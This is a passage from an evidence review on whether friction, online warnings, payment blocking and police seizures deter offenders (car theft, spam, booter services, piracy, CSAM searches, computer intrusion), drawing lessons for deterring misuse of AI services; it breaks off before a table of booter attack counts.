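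More recently, millions of Hyundais and Kias lacked immobilisers. Only 26% of the two companies' 2015 model lines had them as standard, against 96% for all other manufacturers. Until 2020, owners of Hyundais and Kias made theft claims about as often as other drivers. Then videos showing how to steal the cars spread on social media. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) shows that in some months theft claims for the vulnerable cars exceeded an annual rate of 37 per 1,000 insured cars, while the national average stayed below 3. Nothing in this account suggests that arrest had become less likely. The videos removed a limit on capability by teaching people how to steal these cars, although they may also have made stealing them fashionable.

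In February 2023 the two companies began offering a software update that keeps the engine from starting without a key. Updated cars had 46% fewer theft claims than similar cars without the update. Owners chose whether to install it, and those who did may have been more careful in general. But the updated cars also had 50% more vandalism claims, which more careful owners would not explain. The institute attributes the extra vandalism to thieves who broke in but could not start the engine, so fear had not stopped them from trying. The update came with a window sticker meant to deter thieves, so fear or discouragement may have contributed to the reduction in theft, but a good part of it must have come from failed attempts.

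PropertyCasualty360 (2026) reports that Hyundai and Kia thefts fell in 2025 for the third year in a row, largely because of the updates and other anti-theft measures. Thefts of all vehicles in the US fell by 23% that year.

### How many offenders find another way

Some determined offenders find other targets, which is the usual objection to all such measures. When Britain made steering locks compulsory only on new cars, thieves turned to older ones. West Germany required the locks on all cars, old and new, and theft fell at once and stayed down. Offenders may have been just as determined in both countries, but those in Britain could easily find older cars without locks.

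Dutch data allow an estimate of how much car theft shifted to unprotected cars. The European Union made immobilisers compulsory in new cars from 1998, whether or not a particular model attracted thieves, so the timing was close to a natural experiment. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) compared theft rates for 24 car models before and after the device became standard. The immobiliser cut the risk of theft for a protected car by 72%, while the risk for older, unprotected cars rose by about 26%, though the second estimate is imprecise. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016), put the net reduction in car theft at 40%. Displacement cancelled about a third of the benefit. Preventing one theft meant fitting 34 cars at 50 euros each, for a total cost of 1,700 euros.

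Thieves also had to work harder for the protected cars they did steal. For years they needed either a flatbed truck or the owner's key, which they got by searching jackets in restaurants or breaking into houses. After about ten years some learned to reprogram the car's electronics, but that took preparation and technical knowledge that occasional thieves lack. American ignition locks, introduced around 1969, helped cut theft by about a third in the 1970s, but lost much of their effect in the 1980s as thieves learned to force them. The effect of making an offence harder fades, as fear of a police crackdown does, but in these cases it lasted for years, while the effect of most drunk-driving campaigns disappeared within a year.

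Broader reviews suggest that displacement is the exception. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) examined 102 evaluations of situational measures for signs that crime had moved, or that it had also fallen among places or targets the measures did not cover (diffusion of benefits). The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the results by type.

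| Where crime might go | Number of checks | Signs of displacement | Signs of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Another kind of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Another target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Another method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Another time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All checks | 572 | 26% | 27% |

These are percentages of checks, so they don't mean that 26% of offenders moved. Reviewers counted any result consistent with displacement, which is why the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* advises treating the numbers as a general guide. In the 13 evaluations with enough data to compare amounts, less crime moved to nearby places, on average, than was prevented. Later reviews, which pooled effect sizes instead of counting findings, also found that nearby places were at least as likely to benefit as to suffer.

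The reviews are weaker evidence on friction than on displacement, because they combine measures that raise effort with measures that raise risk, and some of the diffusion may be deterrence. An offender who hears of a new scheme but doesn't know its boundaries may avoid a wider area than it covers. He may also assume that offending anywhere in the neighbourhood is now more trouble than it's worth.

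Evaluators can also miss displacement. For example, a burglar who switches to internet fraud disappears from the burglary figures and is unlikely to appear anywhere else. Almost half of the checks for displacement were for movement to another place, usually nearby, and fewer than one in ten were for a change of method. For AI misuse, a change of method or tool is more worrying than a change of place, but the reviews have the least evidence on it.

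When Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, 43% said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented a burglary. Some of the others saw the failure as bad luck and gave up for the day. These accounts are limited evidence that offenders don't always find another way, because 43% is a large minority and what burglars say in an interview may not match what they do.

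When an offence becomes harder to commit, whether offenders switch to another place or method depends mostly on their motives and what they are familiar with. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, career criminals, people paying for an addiction and people seeking money are more likely to find a substitute, while opportunists tend to stop. Even determined offenders usually stay close to the places and methods they know. After policing and road closures disrupted a street prostitution market in London, researchers found little sign that the women had moved elsewhere. Many had been in the trade only because it was an easy way to make money, and they left it.

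Fraudsters can also be reluctant to switch to other offences. In 1996, criminals who copied the identity of other people's mobile phones cost American companies as much as $800 million. The companies eliminated the practice by changing their systems, and the next most common phone fraud, signing up for service with false identification, did not increase. Such technical changes can also make fraudsters more likely to be identified, so the case is better evidence that few fraudsters switched than that difficulty alone stopped them.

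Distance protects some physical targets because an offender has to travel to an unfamiliar place and learn his way around, but another AI tool may be one search away. Displacement is therefore probably more common among misusers of AI than the low rates among burglars and car thieves suggest, at least while other tools can do the same job. The Hyundai videos also show how fast a method can spread. A trick for getting round a model's safeguards can reach thousands of people in far less than the ten years that Dutch car thieves needed.

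### Cutting off payment

Online sellers can replace a website or an email address cheaply, but it is harder to replace a bank that processes their card payments. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected three months of spam, traced the websites behind it and made more than 100 purchases to see who handled the money. They found that a handful of banks processed the payments for 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, replica goods and software. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) places the banks in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, and reports that spammers rarely changed banks because of the cost.

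Discover's *How to Stop Spammers* reports that the researchers suggested Visa and Mastercard refuse to settle payments to the accounts of known spammers. Card companies already blocked some payments for online gambling. Refusing payments would make spamming less rewarding and require more effort, without increasing the risk of prison. The seller could send as much spam as before, but would earn nothing from it until he found another bank.

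The purchases revealed a bottleneck but did not test the effect of closing it. Virus Bulletin was sceptical that closing three banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. Their losses would depend on how long it took to find a replacement and how many customers left in the meantime, and a count of banks doesn't measure either.

Booters sell unlimited attacks for about $20 a month, and their customers need almost no technical skill, so even a small inconvenience can deter them. PayPal closed accounts linked to booters in 2017. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sites' revenue dropped significantly and that their operators turned to cryptocurrency.

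Losing PayPal mostly made booter services harder for customers to buy. PayPal didn't threaten them with anything, but they had to learn how to buy and send cryptocurrency to get a service that had previously taken a few clicks. British police believe that most booter users are minors, many of whom would find that difficult. The effects on operators are harder to separate. An operator who loses a PayPal account loses income, but he may also start to wonder what PayPal knows about him and whom it has told. We can't tell from falling revenue whether he was frightened or only lost income, and revenue doesn't measure the number of attacks.

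The operators who stayed in business found another way to take payments, but they lost customers, or at least sales, as a result. The switch may also have made everyone involved harder to trace, since cryptocurrency does not require the name and bank details that a PayPal account does. In terms of the formula, PayPal raised F and may have lowered p. An AI provider that accepts only verified cards might face the same trade-off if the customers it turns away buy access from anonymous resellers.

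Two other measures made booters harder to find. In October 2016, Hack Forums, then the largest hacking forum, closed its booter section and banned booter advertisements. Sellers scattered to separate channels on the chat services Discord and Telegram, with no central marketplace. Between April and August 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency sent Google at least 25 requests to remove booters from search results, and Vu and colleagues observe that the sites have now almost disappeared from search engines. Experienced customers can still get links from friends, but a curious fourteen-year-old searching Google may never find a seller, and is also the sort of person most likely to give up. Police were seizing sites and arresting people in the same period, so a later fall in attacks would not show how much the search removals contributed.

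### Blocking one site or many

Studies of blocking piracy websites come closer to testing friction alone. An internet provider that blocks a site under a court order stops its customers from reaching it but does not report or fine them. The block mainly makes pirated films harder to get, but some people may also take it as a sign that someone is watching, so these studies don't fully isolate the effect of friction.

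Brett Danaher and colleagues studied several rounds of blocking piracy sites in the United Kingdom. When internet providers blocked one large site, The Pirate Bay, the researchers found no noticeable increase in its users' use of paid services. Blocking many sites at once did lead people to use paid services more. Users could easily replace a single blocked site with another free one, but finding a replacement took longer when many were blocked, and a subscription began to seem like less trouble.

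Steering locks showed the same pattern in Britain and West Germany. This suggests that stricter safeguards at one AI company would mostly send people to its competitors, and that similar safeguards across many services would prevent more misuse. The comparison with piracy is imperfect because pirates had a cheap legal substitute that gave them almost exactly what they wanted, while someone who wants a fake sexual image of a colleague has none and may be willing to search for longer. He may also find an open-weight model, which no internet provider or AI company can switch off once it is on his computer.

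## Experiments with warning messages online

A warning on the screen can reach people seconds before they do something forbidden. Researchers have tested such warnings on visitors to pornography sites, people searching for CSAM and intruders who break into computers. None of these people were misusing generative AI, but they resemble AI misusers more than burglars or car thieves do, because they were at a keyboard and the website usually didn't know their names.

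### The Australian honeypot trials

The best-controlled tests come from a team led by Jeremy Prichard, a legal scholar at the University of Tasmania. The team had a commercial agency build GetFit, a functioning fitness website for men that carried fake adverts for pornography. Anyone who clicked on an advert unknowingly became a participant. Software randomly sent some participants straight to the entrance page of a fake pornography site and showed the others a full-screen warning first. The researchers counted how many clicked "enter", which only brought up a notice that the site was down for maintenance.

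*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which an advert on the GetFit website offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. Between August 2019 and March 2020, 528 people clicked on it. The researchers knew only their IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, but most were probably men aged 18 to 32, because the team had advertised GetFit to young Australian men on social media.

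Without a warning, 60% tried to enter. The share was 43% in a second group, which first read that "It's a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18", and 38% in a third group, which saw the same text with a nine-second cartoon of a man who is arrested after uploading a sexual image.

Both warnings clearly reduced entry, but the 5-point gap between them could easily be chance. With groups of this size, the true difference could be anything from about 15 points in favour of the cartoon to 4 points against it. The text only stated the law, while the cartoon showed someone getting caught, so it remains unclear whether fear of being caught added to the effect.

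Two other trials advertised "barely legal" pornography, in which the performers are adults who may look younger. The team used it as a lawful stand-in for CSAM. *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) compared four warnings. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) added messages that pointed people towards therapy. The table gives the results of all three trials, with "about" marking figures that are rounded or calculated from published odds ratios.

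| Trial | Message before the entrance page | People | Tried to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image sharing | None | 102 | 60% |
| Image sharing | Sharing such images of people who look under 18 is a crime | 177 | 43% |
| Image sharing | Same text with a cartoon of an arrest | 249 | 38% |
| "Barely legal", 2021 | None | 100 | 73% |
| "Barely legal", 2021 | Police may use IP addresses to track users | 81 | about 51% |
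| "Barely legal", 2021 | Viewing may be illegal and lead to arrest | 99 | 48% |
| "Barely legal", 2021 | Possible harm to the viewer | 74 | 62% or less |
| "Barely legal", 2021 | Possible distress for the people shown | 65 | 62% or less |
| "Barely legal", 2024 | None | 100 | about 75% |
| "Barely legal", 2024 | Deterrent message with an image | 117 | 35% |
| "Barely legal", 2024 | Therapeutic message | 120 | about 40% |
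| "Barely legal", 2024 | Therapeutic message with an image | 137 | 47% |

In the 2021 trial, the two messages that mentioned police or arrest did best. The harm messages seemed weaker, and Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) note in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* that those messages' effects were not statistically reliable. The message about tracing did about as well as the message about illegality and arrest. If perceived detection risk mattered most, the tracing message should have done clearly better, since it alone told people how the police might find them.

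In 2024 the therapeutic messages also kept many people out, so legal threats were not necessary either. Of the two messages that came with an image, the deterrent one did better by 12 points, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

Every comparison with the unwarned groups in these trials has the same weakness. People who saw a warning could leave either there or at the entrance page, while the others could leave only at the entrance page. In the image-sharing trial, 98 of the 177 people who saw the text went on to the entrance page, and 76 of those 98 (78%) clicked "enter", compared with 64% of the unwarned people who reached the same page. The warning seems to have filtered out the less determined visitors without putting off those who continued. Some of those who left might have left at any extra page, even one asking them to choose a language. None of the three trials included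 a neutral page, so their results don't show how many.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database that rates crime prevention programmes, gives these warnings its top rating, "Effective", based on the 2021 and 2022 trials. However, the trials measured clicks on an entrance page, which were not crimes. The 40% of unwarned visitors who didn't enter the image-sharing site hadn't given up crime, and the same may be true of the 57% who stayed out after the text warning.

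### Warnings on Pornhub and Google

Field studies cover people who searched for forbidden material, which is a more deliberate act than clicking on an advert. On Pornhub's British site, such a search led to a page with a warning that the material was illegal and a link to a support service. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* dates this warning to March 2021. A year later Pornhub added reThink, a chatbot that directs people to Stop It Now, the foundation's help service.

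Joel Scanlan and colleagues evaluated the combination. According to Ó Ciardha and colleagues, the evaluation found that 82% of 2.8 million warned users did not search for CSAM again in the same session. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation describes the 82% as a share of sessions, which is the safer reading because someone who came back on another day could be counted more than once. The other 18% is about 500,000 cases in which someone searched again after a warning.

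Nobody knows how many of the 82% would have stopped without the warning, so the figure doesn't measure the warning's effect. Pornhub showed them a warning page instead of search results, so some may have stopped because the search had failed. Others may have searched out of curiosity and had no plan to continue. In the honeypot trials, between 25% and 40% of people turned back with no warning. Anyone who reworded their search so that the site didn't recognise it would also count as having stopped. Searches for CSAM trended downwards during the evaluation, which is consistent with a real effect, but a trend on one site can have many causes.

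Google's study has a comparison group. Google has placed a warning above the results of CSAM searches since 2013, and by early 2025 the warning appeared for about 20 million queries a month, including some from people looking for news stories. In most countries, the old version said that the material was illegal and told people where to report it. On 12 February 2025, Google introduced a new version in eleven countries. It still said that the material was illegal, but it added more about the consequences of searching for CSAM and put links to confidential help first.

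Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, compared nine of those countries with Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, where Google showed no such warning before or after the change. Several of the researchers work for Google. They looked at the share of search sessions in which someone who had made one CSAM search made another, and calculated:

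effect = (change in the nine countries) − (change in the five countries)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups alike, such as a season or a worldwide news story. The remaining fall was 3.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 5.0. With only the European countries kept in the first group, the fall was 5.6 points.

The 3.8-point effect comes from replacing an old warning with a new one, so it doesn't measure how much either warning deters people compared with no warning. The new warning's full effect would be close to 3.8 points if the old one deterred nobody, and much larger if the old one already deterred many people.

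The method also assumes that the two groups of countries would have followed parallel trends without the new warning. The researchers had only about three weeks of data from before the launch to check this, and they abandoned a third comparison because it failed the check. The effect temporarily faded in the fifth and sixth weeks after the launch, probably because the arrest of a former politician in Denmark led curious Danes to make a single search that looked like CSAM-seeking and then stop. These one-time searches lowered the repeat rate in the comparison group, which made the new warning look less effective.

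Only 0.73% of sessions in the nine countries included a click on a help link. Even if everyone who clicked would otherwise have searched again, they would account for at most about a quarter of the fall. The offer of help may still have influenced people who didn't click, including any who phoned instead. In the United Kingdom, which already had a help button, the share of sessions with a click rose from 0.5% in the month before the redesign to 1.7% in the month after. Five helplines also recorded immediate increases in website visitors, from about one extra a day in Ireland to 58 in Germany, though the German estimate is imprecise.

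### Warnings where tracing is unlikely

The Tor network hides its users' IP addresses by passing their traffic through several other computers. It also gives access to sites that ordinary browsers can't reach, often called the dark web. Ahmia, a search engine for those sites, blocks searches that contain any of 1,281 banned terms and shows a warning instead of results. The list includes general words such as "porn" because broad sexual searches on Ahmia are strongly associated with seeking CSAM.

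Ó Ciardha and colleagues tested the wording of that warning over 140 days in 2025. Ahmia kept its existing page for the first 70 days, from 23 June. On 1 September it switched to a simpler page with a more prominent link to ReDirection, an anonymous self-help programme. The new page carried either a neutral description of the programme or one of eight messages, with a negative and a positive version for each of four themes: the law, harm to children, control over one's own behaviour, and distress. The negative legal message warned that people who view such images risk arrest and could lose their relationships, job or freedom. The positive one said that professional help might reduce the risk of arrest.

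Ahmia showed everyone the same message for a day, then switched to the next. On every tenth day, it picked a message at random each time it showed a warning. These seven days provide the best evidence on wording because all nine messages appeared on the same days.

People made 19.6 million searches over the 140 days, and 3.1 million of them (about 16%) triggered a warning. The share of warnings that led to a click on a help link rose from 8.73% before the change to 15.67% after it. The neutral message alone reached 12.17% on the random days, so roughly half of the rise may have come from the new layout. All eight other messages had higher click rates than the neutral one. The negative harm message, which said that searching for and viewing the images adds to the harm, had the highest rate, and its odds ratio of 1.76 implies a click rate of nearly 20%. The legal and control messages ranked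 in the middle, and the distress messages had the lowest rates of the eight.

The switch to the new warnings on 1 September did not detectably change the rate of forbidden searches. The choice of message made no clear difference either, including on days with legal warnings. The estimate for the switch was an 8% fall in the odds that a search was forbidden, but the confidence interval ran from a 25% fall to a 13% rise.

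A threat of tracing would have been less credible on Ahmia than on an ordinary website. Tor hides the searcher's IP address, and Ahmia doesn't record addresses or keep lasting identifiers. People who install Tor probably know this, at least roughly. The legal messages therefore mentioned arrest without claiming that anyone was tracking the reader. Credibility may also vary with age. Prichard and colleagues cite an earlier study of warnings about legal pornography in which adolescents rated the threat that "police may be called" as less effective than adults did, possibly because they knew more about the technology.

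Ahmia blocked every forbidden search and showed a warning throughout the 140 days, so the study compared one warning with another, as Google's study did. Its null result therefore doesn't show that warnings fail to deter people on Tor. By Ahmia's count, CSAM searches had already fallen by 57.7% between 2017 and 2024, while its total traffic doubled. Blocking and warnings may have driven away many of the people who were easiest to deter, or sent them to other search engines.

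The data also make a small effect hard to detect. Ahmia records daily totals, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a hundred searches came from a hundred people or from one. In a made-up example, 1,000 people each make one forbidden search in a day, and 300 of them search once more after seeing the warning, for a total of 1,300. A message that persuaded a tenth of those 300 to stop would prevent 30 searches, or about 2% of the total. The estimates for individual messages were uncertain by roughly 10% or more, so a change that small would be hard to detect. Also, if Monday's message kept someone away on Tuesday, Tuesday's message would look more effective than it was.

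Protect Children, the Finnish organisation behind ReDirection, found more hopeful results in a survey answered by over 6,000 people who were searching for CSAM (*Preventive Pathways*, 2026). Of those who had seen a warning, 17% said they had clicked for help or information, and about three-quarters said they had reflected on or changed their behaviour. The second figure combines people who only reflected on their behaviour with people who changed it. People who answer such a survey may also have more doubts about their behaviour than those who ignore it.

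Interviews with people the police had already arrested suggest that warnings are less effective. In the British study *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, most participants (14) had never come across an online warning. The few who had seen one closed the page, clicked back or ignored it. One remembered a message about illegal images and said, "I carried on." An arrested sample leaves out anyone a warning stopped for good, so these interviews are weak evidence of how often warnings work, but they do show that some people read a warning, understand it and continue.

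### Warning banners for computer intruders

Criminologists have also tested warning messages on people who break into computers. Later evidence has changed how the early results should be interpreted. In *Honeypots in the age of universal attacks and the Internet of Things*, Vetterl (2020) reviews these trials and repeats the first.

In 2011 David Maimon and colleagues set up honeypot computers on an American university's network, which intruders could enter by guessing a password. Some of the computers then displayed a banner saying that unauthorised access was forbidden, that the system was monitored and that evidence of crime might go to the police. The researchers recorded 971 break-ins on 86 computers over two months. The banner didn't make intruders leave within five seconds or reduce the number of repeat break-ins. But it did shorten visits. At any given moment, a first visit to a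 computer with a banner was more than twice as likely to end as one to a computer without a banner. In a second experiment with 502 computers, the banner worked best on those with slow connections.

Other trials seemed to produce similar results. Alexander Testa and colleagues reported in 2017 that intruders without administrator rights less often explored the files and changed permissions after seeing a banner. Stockman and colleagues measured average visits of about 15 seconds with a banner and 24 without. Wilson and colleagues found that intruders were less likely to type commands after a banner, though no less likely to return.

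These results are good evidence of restrictive deterrence only if the intruders were people, and Vetterl suspected that most were automated programs. The honeypots in the original trial let an intruder in only after 150 to 200 wrong passwords, which few humans would have the patience to type. A program that guesses passwords usually scans the computer's reply for the characters that mark a command prompt. Some programs can't find the prompt when a long banner comes before it, so they disconnect. A banner could therefore shorten visits without frightening anyone.

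To check, Vetterl repeated the trial on the same network for a year from June 2018 and added a third group of computers, which displayed Latin filler text of the same length as the warning. Across 410 computers and 3,795 break-ins, neither the warning nor the filler text had a statistically significant effect on how long visits lasted, how often intruders returned or how many commands they entered. Only 176 of the sessions included any typing, and those came from 25 IP addresses.

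In his second experiment, at the University of Cambridge, anyone who had guessed a password had to type the number 5 before going further. Out of 78,493 successful logins in a year, 99 passed this test. He then invited those 99 visitors to take a survey about their motives. Four opened it and none completed it.

Vetterl concludes that warning banners on attacked computers have no deterrent effect. He is right about automated break-ins, which are nearly all of them, but there is almost no evidence about human intruders because he had too few to analyse separately. Another honeypot study, published in 2011, judged only 153 sessions to be human out of more than 550,000 connection attempts, which weakens the possible defence that attacks were less automated at the time of the 2011 trial. The positive results from Maimon and Testa therefore shouldn't count as evidence of fear.

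The same problem can arise with AI misuse. When an operation sends its requests to a model through a script, no person may ever see the provider's warning. If the operation's output falls after a warning, the message may have interfered with the script instead of worrying whoever runs it.

### Why warnings work

A warning can remind someone that he might get caught, but it can also interrupt him, appeal to his conscience or offer him help. Most of the messages in these studies did several of these things at once. Even a message about therapy shows the user that the site has detected what he was looking for, which may make him feel watched.

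Two experiments separated the effect of a message's content from that of the interruption, but neither tested offending by people. Vetterl's filler text would have been the ideal comparison if humans had read it. In *The surprising power of a click requirement*, Epstein and Zankich (2022) asked 1,500 people, nearly all from the United States and India, whether they had behaved in various inappropriate ways. Participants saw a strong warning, a weak one or none, and some of those who saw a warning also had to click to continue. Strong warnings reduced admissions more than weak ones, and the required click reduced them further with both kinds of warning, so the wording and the interruption each had an effect. But survey respondents risk losing only some privacy by continuing, while a would-be offender who heeds a warning has to give up something he wants.

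Among the trials on people close to offending, the 2021 "barely legal" experiment is the most useful for isolating the effect of fear, because all four of its warnings filled the screen and required a click. About 27% of people turned back with no warning, 38% with the weaker of the two harm messages, and about half with a message about police or arrest. If we treat the weaker harm message as a rough substitute for a neutral page, about half of the total effect came from interruption and conscience together, and the other half from the legal threat. This split is very uncertain, because the gap between that harm message and each legal message could be due to chance, and some people who turned back at a harm message may have been thinking of the police anyway.

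Besides raising the perceived risk of detection, the legal messages told visitors that the material could be illegal. Some may not have known this, and someone who wants to obey the law might turn back even if he were certain nobody was watching. The image-sharing trial also suggests this, since a message that only stated the law had most of the effect of one that added a cartoon of an arrest.

Conscience seems to matter more for getting people to seek help. On Ahmia, harm messages led to more clicks on help links than legal ones did, whereas in the 2021 honeypot trial legal messages were better at getting people to leave the page. The different outcomes may matter because leaving a page takes little effort, while clicking on a help link means admitting, at least to oneself, that there is a problem. The audiences also differed, since people looking for CSAM on Tor have usually gone further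 in seeking it out than men who click on an advert at a fitness site. A company that tested its warnings only by clicks on help links might choose one that is not the best at stopping people.

None of these studies tracked the same people long enough to show whether they stopped offending. The honeypots recorded single visits, Pornhub and Google recorded single sessions, and Ahmia could not recognise individuals. Umbach and colleagues point out that a user who gives up after the warning looks the same in Google's records as one who closes Google and opens Tor. AI providers' records have the same limitation.

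The participants in the image-sharing trial are the most similar to AI misusers, especially to men who make sexual deepfakes of women they know. They were young men responding to an offer they hadn't been looking for, and they were about to do something that could harm a particular woman. The trial makes it plausible that a clear warning would deter a substantial minority of such casual misusers the first time they see it. There is much less reason to expect a warning to deter fraud gangs or state-backed teams, which already know that their work is forbidden.

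The effect of repeated warnings is also uncertain. Ó Ciardha and colleagues caution that people may respond less to a message the more often they see it, and suggest changing the wording. New wording may hold people's attention, but it won't make a threat credible to someone who has ignored earlier warnings without consequence. The honeypot results come from a first warning, when people had no such experience. Police adverts aimed at booter customers and warnings inside chatbots often reach people who have already got away with the behaviour several times, so their effect could well be smaller.

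## What arrests, seizures and lawsuits did to illicit online markets

In the honeypot trials, researchers randomly chose who saw a warning, so they could compare those who saw one with those who didn't. Closing an illegal website leaves no such comparison group, because every customer loses the site on the same day. Researchers therefore mostly use an interrupted time series. They forecast from the earlier trend what would have happened without the closure, then compare the forecast with what did happen.

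The best evidence comes from booters. Their customers pay a small sum to a website that does the technical work for them, so they are fairly similar to casual misusers of a commercial AI service. Traders on darknet markets, which are Tor websites where people sell drugs and other illegal goods, are less similar because they take more trouble to hide. We can learn little from either group about people who run an open-weight model at home, because they don't rely on a website that police could seize.

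### Forecasting the attacks that didn't happen

Collier, Thomas and colleagues modelled weekly attack numbers from June 2016 to April 2019 in *Booting the Booters* (2019). Many booters use reflection attacks, sending small requests in the victim's name to badly protected servers, which then send much larger replies to the victim. The researchers used data from honeypots that imitated such servers to count the attacks and see where the victims were.

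Attacks were growing by about 1% a week. Suppose there were 100,000 in the week before a seizure. At that rate, there would be about 110,000 ten weeks later. If the honeypots record 75,000 that week, the estimated effect is a fall of 32%, although the raw count has fallen by only 25%. The model also adjusts for the month and for Easter, because attacks vary with the school holidays.

With this method, a coincidence can look like an effect, because anything unusual that follows an event is attributed to it. Collier and colleagues added to this risk by first marking the periods when attacks ran well below the forecast, then looking for events that matched. They found five such periods, and their timeline for those years contains a dozen dated arrests, sentences and closures, so one or two matches could be luck.

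| Event | Attacks compared with forecast | How long the fall lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| British court sentences a 19-year-old over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| US court sentences an author of the attack software Mirai, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
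| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

The court sentences give little support to the idea that heavy punishment frightens booter customers. The teenager in the vDOS case got a suspended sentence, and the Mirai author got home confinement, community service and an order to pay $8.6 million. In April 2017 a British court gave the operator of another booter, Titaniumstresser, 24 months in custody, and in March 2018 an American operator received a three-month prison term. None of the five falls matches either date. Collier and colleagues conclude that court cases have no consistent effect, and note that other events may have disrupted the market around the time of the Mirai sentence.

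### The seizures of December 2018

The FBI took seven working booters offline at once just before Christmas 2018. It closed two of the three largest, and the other ended up with about 60% of the market. Attacks started growing again in March 2019, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name.

Many customers evidently moved to the surviving booter, so the seizures hadn't scared them out of the market. But lost supply doesn't fully explain the ten-week fall either, because a large booter was working throughout. Collier and colleagues suggest that the publicity put some people off, and that others couldn't find a working site or landed on a seized one and read the FBI's notice. Smaller booters also struggled, because a rush of new customers can overwhelm them.

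Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, were more pessimistic about the same seizures. They examined traffic records from two internet providers and from an exchange where networks pass traffic to one another. Requests to the servers used to reflect attacks fell sharply. At the exchange, requests to one type of server dropped to less than 30% of their earlier level. But neither the traffic that reached victims nor the number of systems under attack fell significantly.

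The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kopp and colleagues counted a system as under attack only if it received a large flood of traffic through NTP, the protocol that computers use to set their clocks. Collier and colleagues counted small attacks as well as large ones, and the fall they measured was mostly in attacks through a different protocol, LDAP. Kopp and colleagues also compared the weeks before and after the seizures without adjusting for the season. The seizures may therefore have prevented many small attacks, such as those that knock a rival gamer offline, while hardly affecting the biggest ones.

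Kopp's team had bought attacks on its own equipment from four booters, two of which the FBI later seized. One was back online within three days at a web address registered six months earlier but left unused, and the team's old login still worked there.

### Adverts that threatened customers and left the booters running

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters. The adverts warned that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. The campaign comes closer than any seizure to testing the effect of a threat alone, because it didn't close sites or block payments.

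Collier and colleagues compared the number of attacks on British and American targets, setting both at 100 in June 2016. During 2017 the British trend line had a slope of 3.2 and the American one 5.3. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British one fell to −0.1. If British attacks had kept growing at about 60% of the American rate, as in 2017, the British slope would have been about 4. British attacks stayed flat until August, then spiked and began to grow again. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds.

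In Britain, the vDOS sentence came in the same month as the first adverts, and the NCA was also visiting suspected booter users at home at the time and inviting some to workshops. A police visit is much more frightening than an advert, and these data can't separate their effects.

Police elsewhere in Europe copied the adverts, which allowed a better test. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, evaluated seven campaigns in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden in 2021 and 2022. They made the same kind of subtraction as the Google study of search warnings, using similar countries without adverts as the comparison. Attacks fell by 36% in Portugal and rose by 30% during the second Dutch campaign. The other five campaigns had no statistically significant effect. (Google cut the Norwegian one short, after suspending the advertising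 account for an alleged breach of its rules.)

These results weaken the case for adverts, but the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit. They counted attacks by the target's country, and customers can attack targets abroad. In one booter's records, only 48% of the attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If an advert had stopped a quarter of Dutch customers, attacks on Dutch targets would have fallen by about 12%, which is less than the margin of error in every campaign (roughly 15% or more).

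The same point casts some doubt on the British result. If half of the attacks on British targets also came from abroad, where nobody saw the adverts, those attacks probably kept growing. Attacks from within Britain would then have had to fall enough to cancel that growth. That is a lot to expect from a campaign whose adverts appeared about 12,700 times in January 2018 and drew 517 clicks. The home visits, or something nobody measured, may have contributed to the result.

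The wording also differed. All the British adverts warned about the law, while some of the later ones asked gamers whether they wanted to stop their friends from playing. The Dutch police had found that such social messages drew the most clicks, but, as with the warnings on Ahmia, that doesn't mean they stopped the most people.

Booter customers widely believed that what they did was harmless and more or less legal. Collier and colleagues think the British adverts worked by undermining that belief, mostly among people who hadn't yet bought an attack, rather than by making people weigh the risk of punishment. This is plausible, but it doesn't rule out fear, because someone who learns that an act is a crime also learns that it carries a penalty.

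### Two waves of seizures in 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then working. US police arrested six people, and the NCA arrested an 18-year-old. On 5 May 2023 the FBI seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which it had closed before. Vu and colleagues, some of whom had earlier helped the police monitor and rank booters, tracked what happened next.

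Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave came back, half of them within 42 hours. Most of the revived sites in the first wave kept nearly the same name, and operators gave customers extra days on their subscriptions to make up for the interruption. But the revived sites drew 80–90% less traffic than the originals.

Vu and colleagues estimated from four datasets that the first wave reduced attacks by 20–40%. The table shows approximate weekly counts, with percentage effects calculated from the published models. The models adjust for trend and season, so their estimates are smaller than the raw falls.

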